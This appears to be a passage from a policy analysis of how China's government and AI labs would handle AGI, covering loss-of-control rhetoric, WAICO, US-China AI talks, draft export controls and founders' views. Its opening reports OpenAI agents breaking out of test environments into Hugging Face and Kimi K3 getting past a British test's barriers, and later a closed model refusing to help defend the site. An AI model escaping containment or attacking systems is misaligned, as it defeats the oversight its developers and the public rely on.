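Officials became more specific over the next two months. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). OpenAI's agents had already done this in the United States in July, when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British government test.

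So Graylin's finding may already be a little out of date on what officials discuss, but it probably still holds for what they would negotiate. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, and rely on technical standards, security assessments and state oversight to contain it. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. An official can fear loss of control and still see no need for a treaty if he trusts the Chinese state to prevent it.

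The party may also mean something broader by "human control" than foreign safety researchers do. Arcesati pointed to an essay, published in the party's top theory journal the day before Xi spoke, that leaned towards a definition that includes preserving human judgement and power. Under that definition, an AGI that quietly took over officials' decisions would count as a loss of control even if it worked perfectly. Sheehan and Singer note that AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's. This suggests that leaders would accept an AGI as an adviser or a workforce much sooner than as a decision-maker, and that they would insist on a person who answers to the party at each important step.

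### Sharing with the developing world

Kendra Schaefer found Xi's support for open source notable because there are good reasons to expect a retreat from it. Training costs keep rising, which tempts companies to charge for closed models, and more capable models are more dangerous to release. But she thinks Beijing still sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce.

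Open weights are poorly suited to creating dependence, though, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does later. It depends on China only for the next version, and perhaps for chips and engineers. If Schaefer is right about the motive, China could act on it more effectively with an AGI, by selling cheap access through its own data centres to almost anyone and cutting off any customer it chose. Leaders could describe this as sharing, and many users would see it that way.

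Officials also have a reason ready if they want to stop open releases. Version 2.0 of the framework warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. This warning and the reported plans for export controls show that support for open source has always been conditional.

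China's main institution for sharing AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, but no major Western democracy joined. Graylin lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba among the reported founders.

Xi used the speech to announce what China would give developing countries over the next five years:

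- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.
- Centres for applying AI, developed with six groupings of countries, among them the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS.
- An AI weather-warning system, MAZU, for use in 30 countries.

These offers are useful but small. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if a hundred countries shared them equally. WAICO's agenda includes access to compute and data, but Xi gave no amounts for either, and he didn't promise access to China's best models.

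Observers disagree about the organisation's purpose. It could be a rival to the UN, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks earlier, and a way to set standards before the UN does. Or it could complement the UN's work, since a fund proposed by the UN secretary-general would also pay for skills, data and affordable compute. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second about the programme's content. Governments want that kind of help. In submissions to the Geneva meeting, they ranked building their own abilities first, while most non-government groups ranked safety first.

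Johanna Costigan noted in the DigiChina forum that the speech was meant for countries without frontier labs, which is most of the world. She doubted that China would put respect for diversity ahead of its own political preferences. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on Taiwanese data, which is meant to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Schaefer was also cautious, because China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology have not been very successful. She wants to see a broader range of members first.

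If China built AGI, it could easily offer access to friendly governments through WAICO. Beijing could then claim that no single country dominated AI, while still deciding how much access each government got.

### Agreements with the United States

The oldest agreement on AI between the Chinese and US leaderships concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed, according to the White House, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The short statement included no means of verification. It covered only that decision, so each side could still use AI to find targets, interpret warnings or advise commanders.

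China gives up very little by keeping this promise, because no leader wants to lose control of his own nuclear weapons. China would probably keep it for the same reason, with or without AGI. However, we can learn almost nothing from it about whether Beijing would accept limits it didn't already want.

After Xi's summit with President Donald Trump in September 2026, the two governments described their AI talks differently. On 25 September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said both countries had agreed to the term, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* and a Reuters report from the same month. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Its statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China,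 US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

US officials now use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, so even if China had fully agreed to the American name for the talks, that would not have shown that Beijing expects machines far more capable than humans. The plainer Chinese name suggests that Beijing was content to have the talks without adopting the American view of what they were about.

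The incident channel fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai in July. In a session on cooperation over AGI, speakers argued that rivals don't need common laws if they agree on a vocabulary for incidents, a form for reporting them and thresholds for when to report. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain enemies. Several Chinese contacts also raised the idea, unprompted, of an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they doubted that Washington would keep its agreements.

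China currently has good reasons to want such a channel. On 13 September, less than two weeks before the announcement, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The country that is behind has more to learn from an incident channel because the other side has the most dangerous systems, so China would have the most to report if it took the lead.

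The next exchange was due by November. Both governments give up little by meeting. The harder test of the channel will come when a Chinese lab has an accident that officials would prefer to hide, and it will be whether they disclose it.

### The answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, several leading figures in American AI called for caution. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that progress "should be slower", and Anthropic proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. A researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that the people building AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. On 15 September, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry for its view.

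The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that AI's incredible speed made it all the more important to develop it for good, calibrate regulation and promptly strengthen the safeguards that stop it "getting out of control". This repeats almost word for word a passage near the end of Xi's July speech, including the link between speed and safeguards that the English version of the speech had weakened. Guo's remarks about humanity's collective wisdom, true multilateralism and "inherent and secondary risks" also came from the speech.

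Guo said little that was new, except perhaps that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". This could be a polite objection to American companies setting the terms of a slowdown, or an opening for talks, given that Xi was about to travel to Washington. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The Standard noted that China had not proposed monitors inside companies and was relying on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing.

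A spokesperson who repeats the leader's words probably has no new instructions, and a government in second place has little reason to commit itself early. China would catch up without giving anything away if only the Americans slowed down, but it would lock in its second place if both countries did. Guo's answer kept both possibilities open, so it should not be read as a refusal, and it is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

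### Promises that would cost a leader something

Of China's promises, those about sharing could require it to give up the most. If China led, Xi's call to encourage open source would mean helping rivals catch up. His objection to overstretching national security would be a reason not to keep an AGI at home. And if AI is not to be a "solo performance by a single country", a country with the only AGI would have to give up its monopoly. Xi left himself plenty of room to interpret all three statements. He asked countries to "encourage" open source, which a government can do by releasing its second-best models, and he did not say when a security concern becomes excessive.

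China would therefore probably share the benefits of an AGI more readily than the AGI itself. Offering friendly countries cheap services, training and scientific tools would fit Xi's promises and bring China influence and money. Releasing the weights of the best system would fit those promises equally well, but it would end China's lead, and the speeches don't show that Beijing would accept that loss.

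Nothing Chinese leaders have said commits them to stop a well-behaved AGI project because foreigners are worried, or to wait while a rival catches up on safety. The framework's circuit breakers are for a system that has already become dangerous, and Xi's early-warning and emergency systems are for the same kind of problem. I expect officials would quickly shut down a particular Chinese model if it attacked Chinese networks or defied its operators, because the party would see a threat to its own authority. China would lose less by pausing an AGI project if it had a long lead, but a pause would be much harder to justify in Beijing if a rival were only a few months behind.

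Whether China warned its rivals about an AGI accident would depend on how much the warning revealed. If a Chinese AGI escaped and began to attack computers abroad, China would have a strong reason to use the incident channel, because the United States might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. China would have less reason to report an accident inside a closed laboratory, since the report would reveal how capable the system was and might reveal that China had AGI at all. China has so far not promised to report such accidents or to let foreign testers examine unreleased models. Either promise would be a credible sign of restraint, because keeping it would mean revealing information that China could otherwise keep secret.

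## What the state has done as Chinese models neared the frontier

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi urged countries to encourage open source, two Chinese ministries proposed rules that would give the state a say over which AI models leave the country. Because such rules could lose Chinese companies foreign customers, they are better evidence than a speech of how officials would treat a very capable system. As drafted, they would almost certainly apply to a Chinese AGI.

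### The draft export controls

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology want to add 40 technologies to an export control catalogue that dates from 2001. Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's English summary, counts 23 AI technologies among the 40. The rest come from medicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit six of the AI technologies and restrict 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm.

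Most of the bans concern cyberattacks and sensitive state systems. They cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if the code could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for use in such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

The restricted list is more commercial. It includes the core technology of the largest and best models, agents that plan and use tools, software that finds security flaws, advanced chip designs, and methods for running more than 10,000 AI chips as one cluster. It also includes translation tools for China's minority languages.

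The draft falls under the ordinary law on technology trade, not the regime for dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). In the same week, a department of the Central Military Commission helped issue new dual-use controls on drone parts, but only the two civilian ministries signed the AI draft, so for now Beijing is treating frontier models as valuable commercial technology. Moving AGI to the dual-use list would be one of the first signs that the leadership had begun to see it as a weapon. It would also tighten control a great deal, because the dual-use law covers transfers across the border and the supply of controlled items by Chinese citizens and companies to any foreign person or organisation, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026).

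### Which models would need a licence

A model's core technology means its weights, source code and architecture, together with the methods its developers used to train it and make it run fast. A company would need a licence to export any of this if the model met one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

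The first test uses a number from American policy. President Biden's executive order of 2023 had the same threshold, and California's AI safety law still does, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) pointed out. Analysts estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. The six in the formula stands for the operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to correct it. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) tokens, or about 333 trillion, to reach the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. For the model in the example, that would mean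 about 67 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so a lab that relied heavily on it could reach 10²⁶ with fewer tokens.

No released Chinese model had met the compute test by 20 October. More of them meet the size test, because many Chinese labs save compute with a "mixture of experts" design, which has a huge number of parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test regardless of how much compute was used to train it. ChinaTalk named three others that meet it: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But a lab could avoid the paperwork by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion.

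The ranking test would be harder to avoid. A model can meet it by ranking in the top ten for overall performance, particular skills, number of user requests, safety, training efficiency "or others", and the ministries don't name a ranking body. A cheap, popular model could therefore qualify without being especially capable.

Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data" to need a licence. The cyberspace regulator defines such data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, a model would need a licence only if it met both conditions. On that reading, a lab that trained only on public web pages would not need one, however good its model was.

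The law firms read the ministries' annex differently, and they are probably right. Akin lists training on important data as a separate ground for control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the annex exempts some models that contain only a little important data, but that these models are still subject to the item on core technology. The exemption would make little sense if the annex were a single combined rule. So a model trained entirely on public text would need a licence if it met any one of the three tests.

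The data rules could still affect an AGI. The exemption applies only if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and doesn't substantially improve the model's research abilities in the field concerned. In a training set of 50 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 50 billion, which leaves room for a large archive. But a lab that trained an AGI on grid records or hospital files would do so to make it better at that work, which could breach the second condition. If ministries gave a lab their most sensitive data, the AGI would become more useful to them and harder to export. The obvious solution would be to build two versions, one for the state and one for everyone else.

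The ranking depends on public evaluations, so a Chinese AGI would pass that test as soon as anyone evaluated it in public. Until then, a small and efficient AGI might pass none of the three tests. If leaders knew about it and wanted to keep it in China, they could still do so by administrative order. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that isn't in the catalogue.

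### Access, copies and open weights

The draft distinguishes using a model from possessing it. The commerce ministry said, in answers that IT之家 reprinted, that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this would work for a model on the restricted list.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No export licence |
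| As a small version running on a phone or computer | No export licence |
| From the Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Counts as an export, but an automatic licence is available |
| By downloading newly published weights | Counts as an export, but an automatic licence is available |
| From a foreign company that runs the weights itself under a private deal | Needs an ordinary licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

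A Chinese lab could therefore sell access to an AGI to almost anyone while keeping the weights in China. But the ministry's exemption for apps covers only restricted models, not prohibited ones, so a version trained on core data might be unavailable abroad even through a website.

Selling access from China would also use up scarce Chinese chips. Data centres abroad would relieve the shortage, and the automatic licence makes them easier to use, but Washington has been restricting Chinese firms' access to them. A US Commerce Department rule announced in November requires chip suppliers to get permission before selling to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 330 of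 them would take almost ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The ministry wants licences for open-source releases to be almost immediate, a process it calls 即报即出, roughly "file and go". Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He also thought the new duties could delay or prevent deals between Chinese labs and foreign cloud companies. Once a lab has published its weights, a cloud company can download them, so the ordinary licence would mostly affect closed models.

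Under the draft, a company would have to notify officials before releasing open weights but would not need their permission. That difference may hardly matter for today's models, but it would matter a great deal for an AGI, because officials would need to refuse only once to block it from being released. China had no such checkpoint for open weights before October, and it is best understood as a step that officials could later use to block releases.

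Experience with the existing catalogue suggests that officials would use their own judgement. Companies that want to export a restricted technology must apply to the provincial commerce department both before and after signing a contract. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025) reports that few have ever done so, and that authorities decide case by case without publishing the results. It suggests that a company's fame, its influence on public opinion and the state of world politics may all affect the outcome. An AGI would be an extreme case on all three counts.

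The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for projects that involve training, shared technology or common rules. Beijing could use this to give friendly governments a copy of an AGI while refusing it to others.

### The first registrations

An interim rule took effect on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. It requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any listed technology abroad, even if the transfer was already under way. They must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no similar interim register in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license.

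DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that both had also completed the procedures for open release and for authorising use abroad. "Approval" in the headline is too strong, since registration collects information and is separate from the licence that the final rules would require.

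Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) noted that the announcement named no model versions or destinations. MiniMax said it had registered some recent models and some forthcoming ones, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, which cited Reuters. The ministry therefore now learns about at least some models before the public does. The quick registrations suggest that officials don't want to stop ordinary releases, but don't show how they would respond to a model that frightened them.

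The final rules had apparently not appeared by early December. After the consultation closed on 15 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the measures as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also described them as proposed. It is dated 3 December, though the firm seems to have written it before comments closed.

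### Why Beijing wants the controls

The official reason is safety. The commerce ministry repeated Xi's phrase about "inherent and secondary risks" and warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI to attack critical systems. The worry is reasonable, given what the best American models can now do in hacking tests. Security explains the ban on malicious code and the rules on sensitive data well.

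Fear of misuse does not explain the draft rule on frontier models well. A government that mainly feared misuse, by terrorists for example, would worry most about open weights, but the draft makes open release one of the easiest ways for a model to leave China and private deals with foreign companies one of the hardest.

Commercial motives fit the frontier rule better. Labs that publish their weights usually keep their training code, data and engineering methods secret. The draft protects those secrets, along with chip designs and techniques for running large clusters, while leaving companies free to sell services abroad. ChinaTalk put the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters in a group that seems mainly meant to protect intellectual property. It also quoted a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so he may not separate commercial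 motives from security ones.

Beijing may also want licences to bargain with, since officials can grant, delay or refuse them. The draft came three weeks after the United States and China agreed to talks on advanced AI, and Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors thought Beijing was signalling that steadier relations would not make it "stand still". The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the account linked to the state broadcaster said that work on the revision began in the first half of the year. China also has little to withhold at the moment, because foreign buyers can get better closed models from American companies and the weights of many Chinese models are already public.

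AGI would bring these motives into conflict. Officials with commercial aims would want to sell access as widely as possible. Security officials would want to restrict even API access, because a foreign customer could use it to find flaws in Chinese networks. Diplomats would at last have something that other countries badly wanted. Each group could use the draft to pursue its aims, but we can't tell from it which group would win.

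### What the state can do to a lab

The controls are milder than what officials discussed in the summer. The commerce ministry led the July talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others, according to *陸將嚴控AI技術出口* (United Daily News, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. Officials then planned to stop foreigners from downloading model weights, while still letting them use Chinese models through the cloud. They also considered barring overseas manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced Chinese-designed chips. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that the talks covered unreleased models.

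Some of the companies objected that strict controls would slow Chinese AI and weaken it against foreign rivals. By October, open releases and chip production abroad were both on the list for automatic licences. The labs most likely persuaded the ministry to soften the rules, though officials may have suggested the harsher ideas only to see how the companies would react. The labs' argument about competition was at its strongest then, because China was behind. A lab with AGI would find it harder to claim that restrictions were holding China back.

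Beijing has been much firmer about ownership. In December 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the National Development and Reform Commission led a security review, and the companies had to undo it. According to ChinaTalk, the October draft turns this case into a general rule by requiring companies to register when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreigner. The founders of a lab with AGI could not expect to escape the party-state by selling the company or moving its headquarters.

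In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as leverage. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff could not travel freely and that its parent company held their passports. If officials took these steps when DeepSeek had only just become famous, they would probably also restrict the few dozen people who knew how to build an AGI.

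Licensing gives the state only limited control over an AGI. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A lab could therefore run an AGI internally for months, perhaps to design its successor, without needing the Cyberspace Administration's permission. The AGI wouldn't appear in the October register either, because the register covers only transfers abroad.

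The party has other ways to find out what AI labs are doing. Chinese law requires companies to support party organisations among their staff, and the large internet companies all have them. State investors also hold small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. Similar stakes followed at other internet companies, mostly in subsidiaries that handle news and video, so the original purpose was probably to control content rather than technology. A board member with one vote can't run a lab, but he can ask what the engineers are working on and report the answer.

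### Signs of a sprint

If the leadership believed that AGI was close and decisive, it would probably do more than write export rules. In February 2026, Chan named three signs to look for: China would import every advanced chip it could get, bring its scattered compute under central control, and stop its labs from giving models away. These signs can now be checked against later events.

Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, which suggests that it values building its own chip industry over making the fastest possible progress in AI. In September 2025, regulators told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, after Washington had agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to let the chip in. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved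 a first batch for a few large companies.

Since February, officials have kept using public contracts and cheap electricity to push companies towards Chinese chips within China, while helping them get access to American chips abroad. The draft offers automatic licences to Chinese firms that run their own data centres in other countries, and the Foreign Ministry responded angrily to the November rule on remote access, threatening "necessary measures". Beijing evidently wants its labs to have Nvidia's chips, as long as they don't come to depend on them inside China.

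State funding follows the same priority. In May 2024, the government set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The national fund for AI companies, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than a fifth as much. This would be a sensible way to prepare for a long contest, but chip factories take years to build and would help little if AGI arrived in 2027.

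There is even less sign of centralised compute. The Five-Year Plan's national compute network is meant mainly to cut waste, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek still train separate models and compete for the same customers. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so five labs with equal resources would have to combine them to reach 10²⁶ in the same time. If a Chinese lab suddenly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations without a large new supply of chips, that would strongly suggest the state had pooled compute.

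The third sign has changed the most. In February, labs could publish almost anything without telling the commerce ministry. They now have to register, and if the ministries adopt the draft, they will need a licence, though it will be granted automatically. The state has gained the means to close models but hasn't yet used it. The sign is also harder to interpret because some labs are keeping their best models closed for commercial reasons, so a closed model no longer necessarily means that Beijing ordered it.

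None of Chan's signs has clearly appeared. A secret project could exist without the third sign, since the state could let labs publish weaker models while it developed a better one, but the chips would be much harder to hide. So there was probably no national sprint towards AGI in late 2026, though the registration system and the planned compute network would let one start faster than it could have in February.

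### Takeover, supervision or neither

The state could take over a lab if it wanted to. A 2010 defence mobilisation law lets it requisition private property, and regulators have seized large private companies in peacetime. In February 2018, they took control of Anbang, an insurer that had bought hotels and companies around the world with risky financing. They ran it for two years, during which a court sent its chairman to prison for fraud.

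Jack Ma's case is a closer match for a technology company. Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later, they halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by his payments company, Ant Group. Alibaba paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. But the state nationalised neither company. Alibaba kept its engineers and went on to build the Qwen models. In February 2025, Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

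The party apparently wanted to make Ma obey, and it could do that without owning his company. A founder who reached AGI would know this history, so he would have strong reason to tell the leadership early and offer the system as a gift to the nation. That would remove one of the main reasons for a takeover.

The state would also gain less from owning an AGI company than from owning a factory, because anyone with a copy of the AGI's weights and enough chips can run it. The security services and the armed forces could demand a copy and leave the company in private hands. But they couldn't copy the skill of the people who would build the next version, and a takeover would put that at risk. Researchers might work less willingly under a ministry, and the best of them would be the hardest to replace.

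A takeover would also make foreign chips harder to get. Under the November rule, data centres and chip exporters must check whether a Chinese state enterprise directly or indirectly owns a customer. A private lab might still be able to rent some compute in Malaysia, but a state lab almost certainly could not. DeepSeek already has state shareholders, so its case may soon show how strictly the US government applies the rule.

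Leaving the lab alone is the least likely outcome. Officials have already intervened over a chatbot licence, a $2 billion sale and individual researchers' travel plans, even though the systems involved were well short of AGI. The lab would probably remain a company in name, but state investors might raise their stake, security officers would work inside the building, and key staff would lose their passports. Publishing weights or signing a foreign contract would require permission from well above the commerce ministry.

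If a Chinese lab had AGI well before anyone else, leaders would have time to change this arrangement, and the armed forces would have a strong argument for secrecy. Leaders might then merge several labs into one national project to keep the lead. If an American lab had AGI too, China could lose the race during months of reorganisation, so leaders would have more reason to supply the existing team with chips and money and let it work. In either case, leaders could be pushed towards a takeover by a serious accident, which officials would blame on the company, or by a founder's refusal to hand over a copy.

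## What Chinese labs say they want and how they behave

If officials did not intervene in a lab that had AGI, its founders would make the early choices. Most founders of Chinese labs have talked about AGI for years, and their companies have a record of pricing, releasing and testing models, which together give a fair amount of evidence about what they would choose.

The fullest statement comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting, in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke with potential investors for almost four hours. The transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. But the state-owned outlet Yicai reported from it, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, so a crude forgery seems unlikely.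 The exact wording is less certain, since the outlet Elsewhere, which collected 52 of Liang's remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), warned that some might differ slightly from what he said. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) has 13 exchanges with investors in English.

### What the founders mean by AGI

Liang compares the route to AGI to a staircase. Last year's step was chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this year's is agents. The next is continual learning. People learn a job by doing it, but today's models need someone to supply all the background every time, and Liang thinks this is why AI can't yet replace employees. Once models can keep learning, he expects a "gradual singularity" (渐进的奇点) in which they do everything people can do, including developing better AI,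 followed by robots as the last step.

So Liang's AGI would automate AI research, which is more than the "smart enough to do human work" that visitors to Shanghai heard from other labs. ChinaTalk and Chan collected what several other leaders have said:

- Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". He says he named the company after the "moonshot" of reaching it.
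- Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, said its original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Its founder, Tang Jie, has spoken of research on superintelligence and on "superalignment", the problem of making a superintelligence do what people intend.
- Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, and expects to get there with models that handle more than text.
- Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty. He called it a starting point for superintelligence that can improve itself again and again.

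Wu's statement is the most radical made in public by the head of a large Chinese company, but he also had a commercial interest in AGI. Earlier that year he had described AGI as able to do more than 80% of what humans can, and reasoned that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output. Alibaba rents out computing power, and it had just promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on data centres over three years. Belief in AGI helps justify that spending to shareholders.

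There is better evidence that Liang means what he says. According to Momentum Works, he personally put up 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion), or 40% of DeepSeek's first outside funding round. He also told investors that he would not pursue video generation, 3D models or anything else off the "main line" to AGI, although some of these could make money sooner. A founder who only wanted a high valuation would have had little reason to tell them that.

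Some sceptics of AGI also run large companies. Robin Li, who heads Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Li Kaifu's start-up 01.AI stopped building its own large models. Both examples date from early 2025 or before, but Dowson Tong of Tencent expressed a similar view at Davos in January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, he said that people imagine "one big supersystem" and call it AGI, while businesses use many models for different purposes.

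Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, sat on the same panel. When the moderator asked her about a national policy that doesn't mention AGI, she talked about factories, shops and robotaxis. Her co-founder says that AGI is the only thing worth doing, so Moonshot evidently describes its aims differently to different audiences. Chinese labs can therefore seem to care only about applications at Davos and only about AGI on podcasts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Concordia AI's Brian Tse described the wider Chinese AI community as less focused on timelines and self-improvement than the American one. He is probably right, but the few founders who would decide what to do with an AGI aren't typical of that community.

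### Timelines and the value of being first

None of these founders has given a firm date for AGI, though Yang's "next 10 years" comes closest. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years, which Chan contrasts with American executives' talk of one to five years. Liang told investors that nobody had found a working method of continual learning, though he saw no limit to what larger models could do.

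He doesn't expect any company to hold a lasting lead. He thinks the gap between good labs is a matter of time and cost, so none of them will make windfall profits, and China will end up with three or four serious competitors. He says anyone who tries to keep the gains from AI to themselves will be "abandoned by history" (被历史抛弃).

This belief is convenient for people who are behind, and Liang's own account of AI research gives a reason to doubt it. He agreed that AGI would come without a critical point, but added that progress might become non-linear as AI speeds up the work of building AI. Liang hopes to cut the American lead to six months and then to three, with a fraction of the computing power. If progress does become non-linear, even three months could be too long. None of the founders seems to have addressed this problem publicly.

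### Why the labs give their models away

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese releases of 2026, both have open weights. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models, and calls their systems a serious and growing threat to US security. The developers release their weights for several ordinary business reasons.

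The most obvious benefit of releasing models openly is reputation. Few foreign companies would have tried an unknown Chinese chatbot, but anyone could download DeepSeek's models and check them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that open release, first by DeepSeek and then by Alibaba, put Chinese technology into workflows around the world while American companies kept even their older models closed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site defended itself with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help.

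Reputation brings the labs the foreign customers they need. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese consumers and businesses pay for AI video but hardly at all for text, so a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad.

Openness also helps DeepSeek keep staff. Liang said that releasing models for free gives his researchers a sense of achievement and holds the company together. Even rivals that offer more money can't easily match the credit these researchers get for work that the whole field uses. Liang also called a stable team the one thing he couldn't compromise on, and said he avoids making enemies of other companies partly to protect it.

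The shortage of chips also reduces what a lab loses by publishing its weights. DeepSeek first set a high price for V4 because it feared more demand than it could serve, and later cut the price to a quarter of that, according to Phoenix Finance's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光*. When a lab publishes the weights, other companies can use their own hardware to serve some of the customers it couldn't have served itself, though the lab earns nothing from them.

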